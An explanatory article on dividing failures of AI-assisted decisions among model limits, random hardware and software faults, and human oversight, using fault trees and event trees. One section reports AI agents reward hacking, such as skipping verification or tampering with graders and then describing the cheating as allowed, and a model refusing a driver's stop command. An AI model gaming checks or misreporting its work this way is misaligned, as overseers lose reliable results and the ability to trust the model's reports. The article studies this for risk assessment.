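# Dividing the failures of AI-assisted decisions among model limits, random faults and human oversight

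## The decision pipeline and the basic tools of risk assessment

In many organisations, an AI system advises on a decision and a person makes it. The *decision pipeline* is the chain from the input, through the AI system's output and the person's review, to the action taken. A wrong decision may come from the model, the machinery that runs it, the person reviewing its output, or several of these at once. Engineers who study nuclear reactor safety have analysed failures in a similar way since the 1970s. Their method, *probabilistic risk assessment* (PRA), estimates how likely accidents are by tracing the combinations of events that cause them.

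The example here is a clinic that screens chest scans for tumours. For each scan, the AI system outputs "suspicious" or "clear". A radiologist looks at the scan and the output together, then accepts or rejects the output. The clinic then calls the patient back for more tests or sends the patient home. Each scan is one *case* (reliability engineers call it a demand), and the *case mix* is how often each kind of case occurs. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 patients have a tumour. All the clinic's figures are made-up round numbers.

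### What counts as a failure

A *system failure* is a wrong final decision, whichever part of the pipeline produced it. If the radiologist overrules a wrong AI output, the patient gets the right decision and the system has not failed. The clinic can fail by sending home a patient who has a tumour (a missed problem) or by calling back a patient who does not (a false alarm). It needs to count the two separately because their harms are so different and a single accuracy figure can hide either one. A clinic that sent every patient home unexamined would be right 90% of the time but would find no tumours.

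Sorting every outcome into right or wrong is a simplification. A call-back that comes three months late, for example, is hard to classify as either. The same difficulty arose with nuclear safety systems that only partly work, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) counted doubtful cases as complete failures.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out that "error", "fault" and "failure" have no consistent meaning across standards, and adopts the definitions in ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765. That international standard defines a failure as the end of a system's ability to perform a required function, or its inability to perform within specified limits. By that definition, a model whose maker specifies 90% accuracy has not failed if it errs on 10% of scans. The clinic's decision may still be wrong, so it helps to use "system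 failure" for the wrong decision and separate terms for its causes.

Failures of AI-assisted decisions can have three causes. A *capability limit* is the model's tendency to get certain cases wrong even when everything runs as built, for instance a kind of tumour that was rare in its training data. A *random fault* is a chance departure from the intended computation, such as a flipped bit in a memory chip. An *oversight failure* occurs when a reviewer with a real opportunity to decide correctly accepts a wrong output, rejects a right one or gives the system wrong information.

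The main reason to separate these failures is that they need different remedies. A second server can take over when a random fault disables the first, but it can't fix a capability limit, because both servers run the same model and return the same wrong answer. If a radiologist has only forty seconds per scan, the review process needs to be redesigned, and a better model won't help. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) applies this thinking more widely, with a scheme that links each type of failure to its typical causes, observable signals and suitable engineering controls. It classes hallucination as a model failure and a timeout as a tool failure. It places unclear rules about whom to alert among the human and organisational conditions that influence whether anyone catches the technical failure.

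### Conditional probability and independence

Suppose the AI output is wrong on 100 of the 1,000 scans, and the radiologist accepts 912 of the 1,000 outputs. The probability that she accepts an output is then 0.912. For safety, the more useful number is the conditional probability that she accepts an output *given that it is wrong*, written P(accepts | wrong). This probability is based only on the 100 scans on which the AI was wrong. If she accepts 30 of those outputs, P(accepts | wrong) is 0.30. She then accepts 882 of the 900 right outputs, so P(accepts | right) is 0.98.

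Two events are *independent* when learning that one occurred does not change the probability of the other. The radiologist's acceptance and the AI's error are far from independent, and this dependence helps the clinic. A reviewer who accepted 91.2% of outputs at random would accept about 91 of the 100 wrong outputs and reject about 79 of the 900 right ones. The clinic would then make about 170 wrong decisions, compared with 100 if it always followed the AI.

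Independence between *failures* is another matter, and usually a welcome one. The general rule for two events is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

One can replace P(B | A) with P(B) only when A and B are independent. Suppose a clinic's mains supply fails on one day in 100 and its backup generator fails on one day in 50. If the failures are independent, the clinic loses both on one day in 5,000. But if half of all mains failures come from floods that also disable the generator, it loses both on at least one day in 200, even though each device on its own is as reliable as before. Similarly, a blurred scan can cause a model and a radiologist to err on the same case.

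### Working backward: the fault tree

PRA uses two kinds of diagram to organise these calculations. A *fault tree* starts from an unwanted outcome and works backward to the combinations of causes that could produce it, while an *event tree* starts from an initiating event and works forward to its possible consequences (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*).

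A fault tree puts the unwanted outcome at the top and connects it to the causes below through logic gates. An OR gate means that any one of the causes is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them must occur. The NRC study illustrates both with the power supply to a reactor's emergency systems. These systems need both alternating and direct current, so losing either one disables them (an OR gate). If each has a failure probability of 0.001, the probability of losing power is close to 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002. The exact figure is lower by the probability that both fail, which is one in a million if the failures are independent. The alternating current can come from the grid or from diesel generators on site, so it fails only if both sources fail (an AND gate), and the probabilities of the two failures multiply.

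For the clinic, the top event is "wrong final decision about a scan". Below it is an OR gate with two inputs:

- **The radiologist accepts a wrong output.** This needs an AND gate: the output is wrong, and she accepts it given that it is wrong. "The output is wrong" has an OR gate of its own, with a capability limit, a random fault and wrong information (she loaded another patient's scan) beneath it.
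- **The radiologist rejects a right output.** This is also an AND gate: the output is right, and she rejects it given that it is right.

Suppose 97 of the 100 wrong outputs come from capability limits, 2 from wrongly loaded scans and 1 from a random fault. The probability of a wrong output is 0.097 + 0.002 + 0.001 = 0.10, and the probability that an output is wrong and gets through is 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03.

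Even without numbers, an analyst can use the tree to find the smallest combinations of failures that suffice for the top event, called *minimal cut sets*. In the clinic, a capability limit or a random fault does harm only if the radiologist also accepts the result. If she rejects a correct output, that mistake alone is enough for the top event, because the pipeline has no further check after hers.

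A fault tree includes only the paths to failure that the analyst identifies. According to the NRC study, nobody can prove that a complex tree contains every significant path, and two analysts are likely to draw different trees for the same system, although both trees may be logically correct and give the same probability.

### Working forward: the event tree

The clinic's event tree begins when a scan arrives. It splits first on whether the AI output is right or wrong, then on whether the radiologist accepts or rejects that output, which gives four branches. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the overall probability of that branch.

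| AI output | Radiologist | Probability | Scans per 1,000 | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts | 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.882 | 882 | Right |
| Right | Rejects | 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.018 | 18 | Wrong |
| Wrong | Accepts | 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.030 | 30 | Wrong |
| Wrong | Rejects | 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.070 | 70 | Right |

A scan can follow only one branch, so the probabilities of different branches add. The probability of a system failure is 0.018 + 0.030 = 0.048, or 48 scans in 1,000. (Rejecting a wrong output leads to a right decision only because the clinic has just two options. With three or more, the radiologist could replace one wrong answer with another.)

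The multiplication does not assume independence, because 0.98 and 0.30 are already conditional on what the AI did. In the NRC study's trees, each success or failure is likewise conditional on everything earlier on its branch. Sometimes an earlier event removes a fork. If a reactor loses all electric power, its emergency cooling cannot run, so the analyst draws no "cooling works" path from that point. The clinic would lose a fork if it filed every "clear" output without showing the scan to the radiologist. If the AI missed a tumour, the patient would then go home with probability 1, and there would be no oversight failure because the radiologist never had the opportunity to catch it.

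Review cut the clinic's errors from 100 to 48, but it may have barely reduced the number of missed tumours. Suppose the AI alone misses 10 tumours and raises 90 false alarms. The radiologist accepts 6 of the misses and 24 of the false alarms. She also overrides some correct outputs, dismissing 3 real tumours and calling back 15 healthy patients. The pipeline as a whole then misses 9 tumours, one fewer than the AI alone, and raises 39 false alarms, less than half as many as the AI alone.

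The tree also lets the clinic compare remedies. If everything else stays the same, halving the AI's error rate reduces failures from 48 to 34 per 1,000, and halving the rate at which the radiologist accepts wrong outputs reduces them to 33. Eliminating random faults prevents less than one failure per 1,000.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, build a general formula on the same idea. They write the expected loss from a decision as

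E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H],

where F is a failure of the AI system, H is harm, A is the level of automation and S is the severity of the harm. An organisation can work on P(F) through testing, or on P(H | F, A) through oversight. Their illustration is the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after installing faulty software. They calculate that better testing would have cut the expected loss to $45 million and stronger oversight to about $74 million. These dollar figures deserve little weight: the calculation infers a 98% chance of failure from the size of a single loss, and one accident cannot establish a probability. The formula also assumes that harm occurs only when the AI system has failed. For the clinic, that would leave out the 18 scans on which the radiologist overruled a right output.

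### Where the method comes from

Nuclear engineers needed probabilities for accidents that had never happened. By 1975, US commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting their fuel, so engineers had no meltdowns from which to calculate a rate. Guesses varied enormously. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) recounts a dispute over how likely a reactor was to suffer a disturbance and then fail to shut down. General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion, while experts in three countries put them between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

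Bell Labs had devised fault trees in 1962 for the US ballistic missile programme. Ten years later the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to apply them to reactors. His team found that fault trees alone could not handle the interactions among a reactor's safety systems, so it used event trees to lay out the possible accidents and fault trees to calculate the probability of failure at each fork. The resulting *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400) estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The commission had been used to thinking of it as one in a million. According to Wellock, the main contributors to the risk were seemingly minor events: small leaks, human error and single causes that disabled several components at once.

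The method therefore included human error from the beginning. The study's fault trees included the probabilities of errors by operators and maintenance workers alongside the failure rates of pumps and valves, and in many cases human and maintenance causes outweighed hardware causes. The study also did not treat human failures as independent of one another. Hamza notes in *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events* that assuming independence between these failures can make the estimated probabilities of human error unrealistically small.

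Many of the component failure rates in the original study were uncertain by a factor of 10 or 100. The NRC's short history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), says that the original study's executive summary presented the low accident probabilities with a confidence that hid this uncertainty. An outside review still praised the methodology. The NRC partly rejected the study in 1979, but after the Three Mile Island accident that year, the study's insights were incorporated into regulation.

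A clinic is better placed than Rasmussen was to measure failures, because it can follow up its patients and count many of its wrong decisions directly. It needs the trees mainly to find out where those decisions went wrong. But it is worse placed to recognize failures as they happen. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) observes that classical PRA assumes analysts can identify most ways of failing in advance, and that AI systems, especially language models, can fail in ways that mask the error. While a failed pump shows up as a loss of pressure, a wrong "clear" looks the same on the radiologist's screen as a right one.

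## Capability limits: errors of a model that is running as built

Suppose a follow-up examination shows that the clinic's AI system marked a scan "clear" although the scan shows a tumour. An engineer runs the same scan on a second server with freshly tested memory and gets "clear" again. That points to a capability limit rather than a random fault.

### The definition and its marks

To define a capability limit exactly, take a class of cases *k* and the model's error rate on that class when everything runs as built:

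e_k = P(wrong output | the case belongs to class *k* and no fault occurs).

The model has a capability limit on any class for which e_k is above zero. Practically every model has some, so the clinic needs to find out which classes they affect and how large they are. A limit exists before anyone sees an error. For example, a model that cannot recognise a rare tumour has that limit even in a month when no patient with the tumour comes in.

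A capability limit persists on healthy hardware, as the engineer's second run showed. A language model's answers may vary from one run to the next, but its error rate on the case persists. Its errors cluster in certain kinds of case, whereas a flipped bit can spoil any scan. The limit goes away only when someone changes the model, its inputs or its permitted use. The clinic could retrain the model on more examples of the rare tumour, buy a sharper scanner, or stop using the model for patients likely to have that tumour.

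A model may fail on a kind of case that a radiologist would not think to name. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, trained a fairly standard neural network to outline the liver on CT scans, using a data set from 131 patients. It did well on the test scans, scoring 0.857 on a scale where 1 means an exact match with the correct outline. They then calculated whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the model's error, and changed each one very slightly in that direction. A person would hardly notice the difference, but the model's outline became clearly worse. Developers can make a model more robust by training it on such altered images, but this takes more computing power and can reduce the model's accuracy.

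### Malfunctions and insufficiencies in car-safety standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) makes a similar distinction for cars in two separate standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and its vocabulary, *Road vehicles* (2018), defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a component or system to fail. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers functions that are insufficient even though nothing is broken.

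*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that an insufficiency, which can be a gap in the requirements or a technical limitation, produces dangerous behaviour only in specific circumstances, which the standard calls *triggering conditions*. If a braking system cannot recognise pedestrians against a low sun, the low sun is the triggering condition, as the rare tumour is for the clinic's model. A technical insufficiency is therefore very close to a capability limit. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) notes that ISO 26262 does not adequately cover such insufficiencies in AI components, while ISO 21448 explicitly includes them.

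ISO 26262 covers both random and systematic failures, so that distinction does not separate the two standards. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* quotes its account of systematic software failures, which have a definite cause that only a change to the design, the documentation or something similar can remove. A capability limit also fits that description, and ISO acknowledges that one could interpret insufficiencies as systematic faults. It keeps them separate because they need different measures. Engineers applying ISO 26262 assume that the intended function is safe and look for deviations from it. They can compare ordinary code with its specification, but no one has specified which patterns of pixels make a tumour.

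A later document on AI in cars, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), lists output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors separately. A scheme with only one category for non-random technical failures must include programming mistakes in it. Suppose the clinic's software mirrors every scan from one brand of scanner before the model receives it. The resulting errors recur on working hardware, affect one kind of case and stop only when someone changes the software. They belong with the capability limits, provided that "the model" includes the code that prepares its inputs, even though the fix is a patch rather than retraining.

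ISO 21448 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, as does ISO 26262. It mentions drivers who stop paying attention while a driver-assistance system is running, and drivers who think a function is on when it is off. In a decision pipeline, inattention by a driver who had a real opportunity to intervene is an oversight failure. The standard includes such behaviour because a manufacturer can foresee it and design against it. Its scope depends on what the manufacturer has to prevent, so it does not neatly separate failures by which component erred.

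### Hard cases for the definition

**The input lacks the needed information.** A tumour may be too small for the scanner to resolve, in which case no radiologist could find it in that image either. Missing it still counts as a capability limit, because the definition concerns the model with the inputs it receives, and a better scan would remove the error. The clinic can show the same images to several experts before it decides what to fix. If they also miss the tumour, it should spend its money on the scanner. The clinic's system has a further limit with badly blurred scans, which it cannot mark as unreadable because it can output only "suspicious" or "clear".

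The reason the information is missing also matters. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) sort the problems of cameras, radar and laser scanners by origin. Damaged hardware, poor calibration and software errors are faults in the sense of ISO 26262. Fog and rain are conditions that expose a sensor's limits, so they fall under ISO 21448. Some problems combine the two. For example, a scratched lens might be good enough on a clear day but useless in fog.

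**The data are out of date.** A language model whose training ended before a hospital changed its dosing guideline may recommend the old dose. The model is running as built, so this is a capability limit. The errors appear on any server, affect only the drugs whose guidelines changed, and stop if someone retrains the model, adds the new guideline to its input or bars it from dosing questions. If the hospital built the system to look up the current guideline and the connection timed out, the cause is a random fault, though the patient gets the same wrong dose. The hospital needs logs to distinguish the two cases because the output is the same in both.

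**The model succeeds only with a better prompt.** Suppose a model that summarises patient records often omits allergies unless the prompt asks for them by name. The model is in one sense capable of the task, but the pipeline runs it with a particular prompt, settings and tools, and that configuration fails. It makes sense to define capability limits for the whole configuration, which also means that a published error rate applies only to the configuration the researchers tested. Under this definition, rewriting the prompt is an easy change to the inputs.

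Errors are harder to classify when doctors write their own prompts. Typing the wrong age is an oversight failure, but a doctor who asks a correct question in words that the model handles badly has arguably done nothing wrong. Unless the hospital has taught her how to phrase the question, it should record the error as a capability limit, since other doctors will run into the same problem.

**The case mix shifts.** Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 patients at the clinic have scarred lungs, and that the AI errs on 30% of their scans and 5% of the others. That makes 60 + 40 = 100 wrong outputs, all treated here as capability limits for simplicity. The clinic then begins screening retired miners, and the share of patients with scarred lungs rises to half. The AI now errs on 150 + 25 = 175 scans per 1,000. Its error rate on each kind of patient has not changed, but the same limit now affects more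 patients. A new scanner that produces different-looking images, however, can change the error rates themselves.

### An agent that could do the task but cheats

AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, can return a bad result even when they are able to produce a good one. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes the security startup Gray Swan's explanation that a model that developers reward for passing a check can learn to pass it without doing the task. This is usually called *reward hacking*. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on tasks that offered shortcuts such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the functions that grade the work.

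Models differ widely in how often they cheat. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports Gray Swan's December 2026 results from 25 scenarios, where rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1%. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated at a rate of 11%, and Grok had the highest rate, 78% (IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*). The rates appear to depend on the choice of tasks as well as the model. They also apply only to tasks that offer an opportunity to cheat. If 5% of a company's tasks offered one, a model that cheated on 62.8% of those would cheat on about 3% of all tasks. Even at the lowest rate, 0.8%, agents that met 500 opportunities a day would cheat about four times a day.

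Cheating fits the definition of a capability limit because it happens on working hardware, is concentrated in tasks with a weak check or an answer key the model can reach, and can be reduced only by changing the model, its instructions or its access. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's creators, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" sometimes help. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found attempts to cheat by every model it tested. Over 475 runs each, GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 14.1% and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%. According to The Decoder, the institute concluded that training techniques substantially shape this behaviour and that raw capability is not the only influence.

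The argument for a fourth category is that "capability" is the wrong word for something a model can do but doesn't. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, gave 30 spoken driving commands to each of four language models. Some models took many seconds to respond, which is too slow for steering and is an ordinary capability limit. One model refused an instruction to stop. The paper treats this refusal as a problem of *value alignment*, which ISO's document on AI in cars defines as behaviour in line with human values and the intent that people expect of the system. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* gives a reason not to separate alignment from capability. It treats alignment as one more system requirement, so a model that ignores its users' intent has failed a requirement, much as a model that misses tumours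 has. It also warns that a system can meet its intent perfectly and still cause harm.

A fourth category would require investigators to establish what the model could have done. They could close off the shortcut and run the task again to see whether the agent had the ability to do it honestly. If it fails, it cheated on a task that was also beyond its ability. Asking the model is not a reliable substitute. In the AI Security Institute's experiments, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often described it as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. Other errors would also be hard to classify. Feakins and colleagues point out that it remains unclear whether hallucination is an alignment problem, a technical one or both.

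With only three categories, nobody has to settle these questions before counting the failures, and the clinic's fault tree needs no new branch. But a manager who reads "capability limit" may buy a more capable model, which may cheat just as often and hide it better. It seems best to count cheating as a capability limit when calculating the probability of a system failure, but to record it as a separate class with its own tests and remedies.

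### Error rates by class of case

Sources disagree about whether a failure rate is a sensible measure for a model. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* objects that engineers developed such rates for hardware parts that fail at random. It argues that software failures are systematic, and that treating them as random does not help anyone find the underlying design problem. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, argues that only statistics can establish how good a neural network is, because nobody can trace its wrong answer to a faulty line of code and correct it.

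The two positions are more compatible than they look. A model may give the same answer to the same scan every time, but which patient comes in next is a matter of chance. The error rate is therefore a property of the model and the case mix together. It tells the clinic how many errors to expect and very little about their cause. Separate rates for different classes of case recover some of that information. If w_k is the share of cases in class *k*, the overall error rate is

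e = w_1 e_1 + w_2 e_2 + … + w_n e_n.

Wiesbrock shows how badly a test can mislead when it uses the wrong weights. In one example, a model recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester tries it on 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%, while another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and gets 86%. Neither made a mistake in testing. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the model's accuracy there would be 90.7%. Both testers would have got this figure if they had weighted their results by that ratio.

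An average error rate can also hide a group for which the model works badly. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a railway requires its detector to miss no more than one in 100 million people on the track. The detector misses one in 10 billion people with light skin and one in 50 million people with dark skin. If the two groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly the permitted rate, although the detector misses people with dark skin 200 times as often as people with light skin.

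Wiesbrock says a tester should keep dividing the cases until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each class, though he admits that this is hardly achievable in practice. Finer division also leaves fewer test cases in each class. Suppose the clinic's test set contains only 20 scans of scarred lungs and the AI errs on 6 of them, or 30%. If such patients make up half of the case mix, chance variation in those 20 scans alone makes the overall error rate uncertain by roughly ten percentage points in either direction. Reweighting corrects the proportions but does not remove the uncertainty from having so few scans.

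### What a test with no failures shows

For safety-critical uses, the best test result is no failures, but the usual formulas don't work in that case. Wiesbrock gives a common approximation for the range of plausible failure rates, p̂ ± z√(p̂/n), where p̂ is the observed failure rate, n is the number of test cases and z depends on the chosen confidence level. If the model has no failures in the test, p̂ is zero and the range shrinks to zero, as though the test had proved that the model never fails.

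A better bound comes from working out how surprising a clean test would be. If the true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability that the model passes all n of them is

P(no failures) = (1 − p)^n.

To get an upper bound at 95% confidence, find the value of p at which this probability is only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

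p ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%. This does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.3%, or that 0.3% is the best estimate. The true rate could be far lower, but this test is too small to show it. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 cases without a failure, and reaching the railway's target of one in 100 million would take 300 million.

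The bound applies only to the kind of case the clinic tested. If 50 of the 1,000 scans show scarred lungs, a test with no errors puts the error rate for those patients below about 6%, not 0.3%. The calculation also assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases seen in actual use, and that neither the case mix nor the model's configuration changes afterwards. The bound does not cover inputs chosen to make the model fail, such as the altered liver scans.

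Test images can easily fail to be independent. If the 1,000 images are ten near-identical slices from each of 100 patients, the clinic has closer to 100 independent cases, and the bound rises towards 3%. Reusing the test set can also invalidate the bound. If engineers adjust the model after each failure until it passes the same 1,000 scans, the final clean result reflects those adjustments and no longer bounds the error rate on new patients.

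The derivation also assumes that the tester recognises every failure. If the tester misses a random half of them, the bound doubles to 0.6%. If an agent has learned to satisfy the check without doing the task, the tester may notice none of its failures, and then even a million clean runs would set no bound on how often the agent does this.

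## Random faults and chance variation in a model's answers

Suppose the engineer's second server had returned "suspicious" for the scan that the first server marked "clear". A flipped bit in the first server or a defect in the software that runs the model could explain the difference. If the clinic reads its scans with a language model, the cause could also be the randomness with which such a model normally chooses each word. People call all of these causes "random", but they need different remedies. The clinic can replace a failing chip and the software's maker can correct a defect, but the random choice of words is part of the model's design.

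### How a flipped bit changes an answer

A computer stores a number as a row of bits, and when a fault flips one bit, the effect depends on which bit it is. In the common 32-bit format, one bit holds the sign, eight hold the exponent (the number's scale) and 23 hold its digits. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces a flip in the highest exponent bit of a value near 0.2. The flip multiplied the value by 2^128, turning it into 6.8 × 10^37. A flip in the lowest digit bit would have changed the same value by about 0.000000015.

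A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each time, it calculates a score for every token that could come next. If a number is corrupted early in this calculation, the error may shrink to nothing in later steps, or it may push a wrong token's score above the right one's. The model then calculates the next token from text that includes the wrong one.

Engineers call a fault *masked* if the output stays the same, and *detected* if the program crashes or reports an error. In *silent data corruption*, the program finishes normally but gives a wrong result without warning. This is the dangerous outcome for the clinic because the radiologist could accept the wrong result, whereas a crash leaves no output to accept.

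Computer memory often uses error-correcting codes, extra bits that typically let it repair one flipped bit and detect two. But Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) explain in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that these codes can miss three or more flips. They also do not cover errors that arise during a calculation or on an unprotected connection.

Most corrupted values look ordinary, so software that checks for absurd values can miss them. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated lasting defects in a data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit), the type of chip that runs most large models. Of 600 million corrupted values, only 1.01% were infinite or "not a number", the signs that such checks usually look for. About half had become zero, and the other 48% were plausible but wrong numbers.

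### What happens after a fault

To study how flipped bits affect a model, researchers flip some on purpose and compare the output with that of a clean run, a method called *fault injection*. Chai and colleagues tested six small language models with between 124 million and 3.2 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They made 4,000 runs per model and flipped one to eight randomly chosen bits in each run. The share of runs with abnormal results, averaged over the models, rose from 21.7% with one flipped bit to 85.6% with eight. A result counted as abnormal if the run crashed or any output token changed, so an abnormal result was not always a wrong answer.

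The increase is close to what independent faults would produce. If each fault has a 21.7% chance of causing an abnormal result, the chance that at least one of eight does so is 1 − 0.783^8, or 85.9%. Crashes made up most of the increase. Silent corruption grew much more slowly, possibly because crashes ended many runs before they could produce a wrong answer. Flips of the highest exponent bit silently corrupted up to 24.2% of runs, compared with less than 1% for flips of low-order bits.

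In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped one bit per run in three models with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters and measured how often the final answer was still correct. They repeated this ten times per question across 13 tasks. Accuracy fell by up to 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice tasks and by up to 5.01 points on mathematics and programming. On one set of yes-or-no questions, average accuracy fell from 83.7% to 79.5% when the fault hit the calculation of the first token. Later faults hardly affected accuracy on such questions because the model had already given its answer.

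These drops are much smaller than 21.7% mainly because the two studies counted different things, and a changed word often leaves the answer correct. The faults also differed. Huang and colleagues altered only the model's stored parameters and intermediate results, while the faults in the other study could also corrupt memory addresses, which often crashes the program. Neither study reproduces every real defect. In simulations by Tung and colleagues, single-bit flips made up less than 40% of bit-flip events, and exponent bits flipped less often than the others.

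A corrupted answer can also look like an ordinary hallucination. In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the parameters of several models. At high error rates, the models produced meaningless strings of tokens. At low rates, most of the bad answers were fluent text with contradictions or faulty reasoning. Some of these may have been the models' usual mistakes, because the lowest rate in the study was one flipped bit per trillion. A model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters has only 112 billion bits, so about nine in ten runs at that rate would contain no flip.

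### How often faults happen in service

These figures are rates *given a fault*, because a fault-injection study sets the probability of a fault to 1. The rate in service is the rate given a fault multiplied by the probability that a fault occurs. If one scan in a million had a fault and 21.7% of faults changed the output, about one scan in 4.6 million would be affected.

Altenbernd and colleagues cite company reports of six incidents of silent corruption in a 54-day training run at Meta, and one every one to two weeks during the training of Google's Gemini models. Meta's run used up to 16,000 GPUs, so its rate was roughly one incident per 400 years of running a single GPU. That figure includes only the incidents Meta noticed, and training differs from answering users' requests. Still, if the clinic's hardware is similar, nearly all of the one wrong output per 1,000 scans that its fault tree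 attributes to random faults would have to come from dropped connections and other such failures, not bit flips.

An average fault rate across many machines can mislead because faults cluster on particular machines. According to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), silent corruption affected about 1 in 1,000 machines in Meta's fleet. Brief disturbances such as radiation are a comparatively rare cause on the ground. Ageing parts and manufacturing defects are a growing concern in large systems, and they can cause errors that are permanent or that appear only under certain conditions, such as high temperature. A clinic that happens to get a defective chip may therefore see the same error repeatedly.

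### Three software bugs that looked random

Bugs in the serving software, which passes requests to a model and returns its answers, can be just as erratic. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such bugs, which degraded answers from its Claude models in August and September 2025.

From August 5, 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers, which were set up for a forthcoming version that accepted much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, a programming tool, during this period had at least one misrouted message.

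The share of users affected was much higher than the initial share of requests affected, partly because people send many requests. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user would have a 30% chance of at least one misrouted request after sending about 44. The requests were not independent, however, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. As a result, some users had a series of poor answers and others had none.

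The second bug began on August 25 with a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not fit. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions, and obvious syntax errors appeared in code. Bit flips can cause a similar symptom. Wen and colleagues found answers that mixed English and Chinese, and Huang and colleagues saw one model switch from English to Chinese. Engineers therefore cannot tell from stray characters whether the hardware or the software is at fault.

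The history of the third bug goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic found that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token because two parts of the calculation used different levels of precision and produced different results for which token that was. Engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding another defect. A fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (a batch is a group of requests that a server processes together). The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the bug's behaviour.

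Each bug had a definite cause, but users could not see which server handled a request or what else was in its batch. As these conditions changed, good and bad answers alternated with no visible pattern. The three bugs also overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms, so users' reports did not point to a single cause.

The company's usual evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes and partly because the evaluations were too noisy. Suppose a model answers 90% of 1,000 test questions correctly. The standard error of that score, which measures how much it varies by chance, is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. Misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower the score by at most 0.8 points, which is less than one standard error. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the failed conversations. The company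 has since developed more sensitive evaluations and decided to run them continuously on the servers that handle real requests.

Such bugs are hard to classify. The software that mirrored scans from one brand of scanner caused errors on one kind of case, so those errors belonged with the capability limits. The failures at Anthropic depended on the server and the batch, and chance largely determined which requests they affected. The clinic can reasonably treat a bug of this kind as a random fault when calculating the probability of a wrong output, but should treat it as a design error when choosing a remedy, because a second server with the same software may have the same bug. It also should not assume a constant failure rate, because the share of misrouted requests grew twentyfold between the first days and the worst hour.

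### Random choice and rounding

A language model can give different answers to the same question even when the hardware and software work correctly, because it draws each token at random according to the probabilities it computes. If "clear" has a probability of 0.9 and "suspicious" 0.1, about one run in ten returns "suspicious". A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens, and at temperature zero the model always picks the top one. The draw is part of the intended computation, so a wrong answer that results from it reflects a capability limit.

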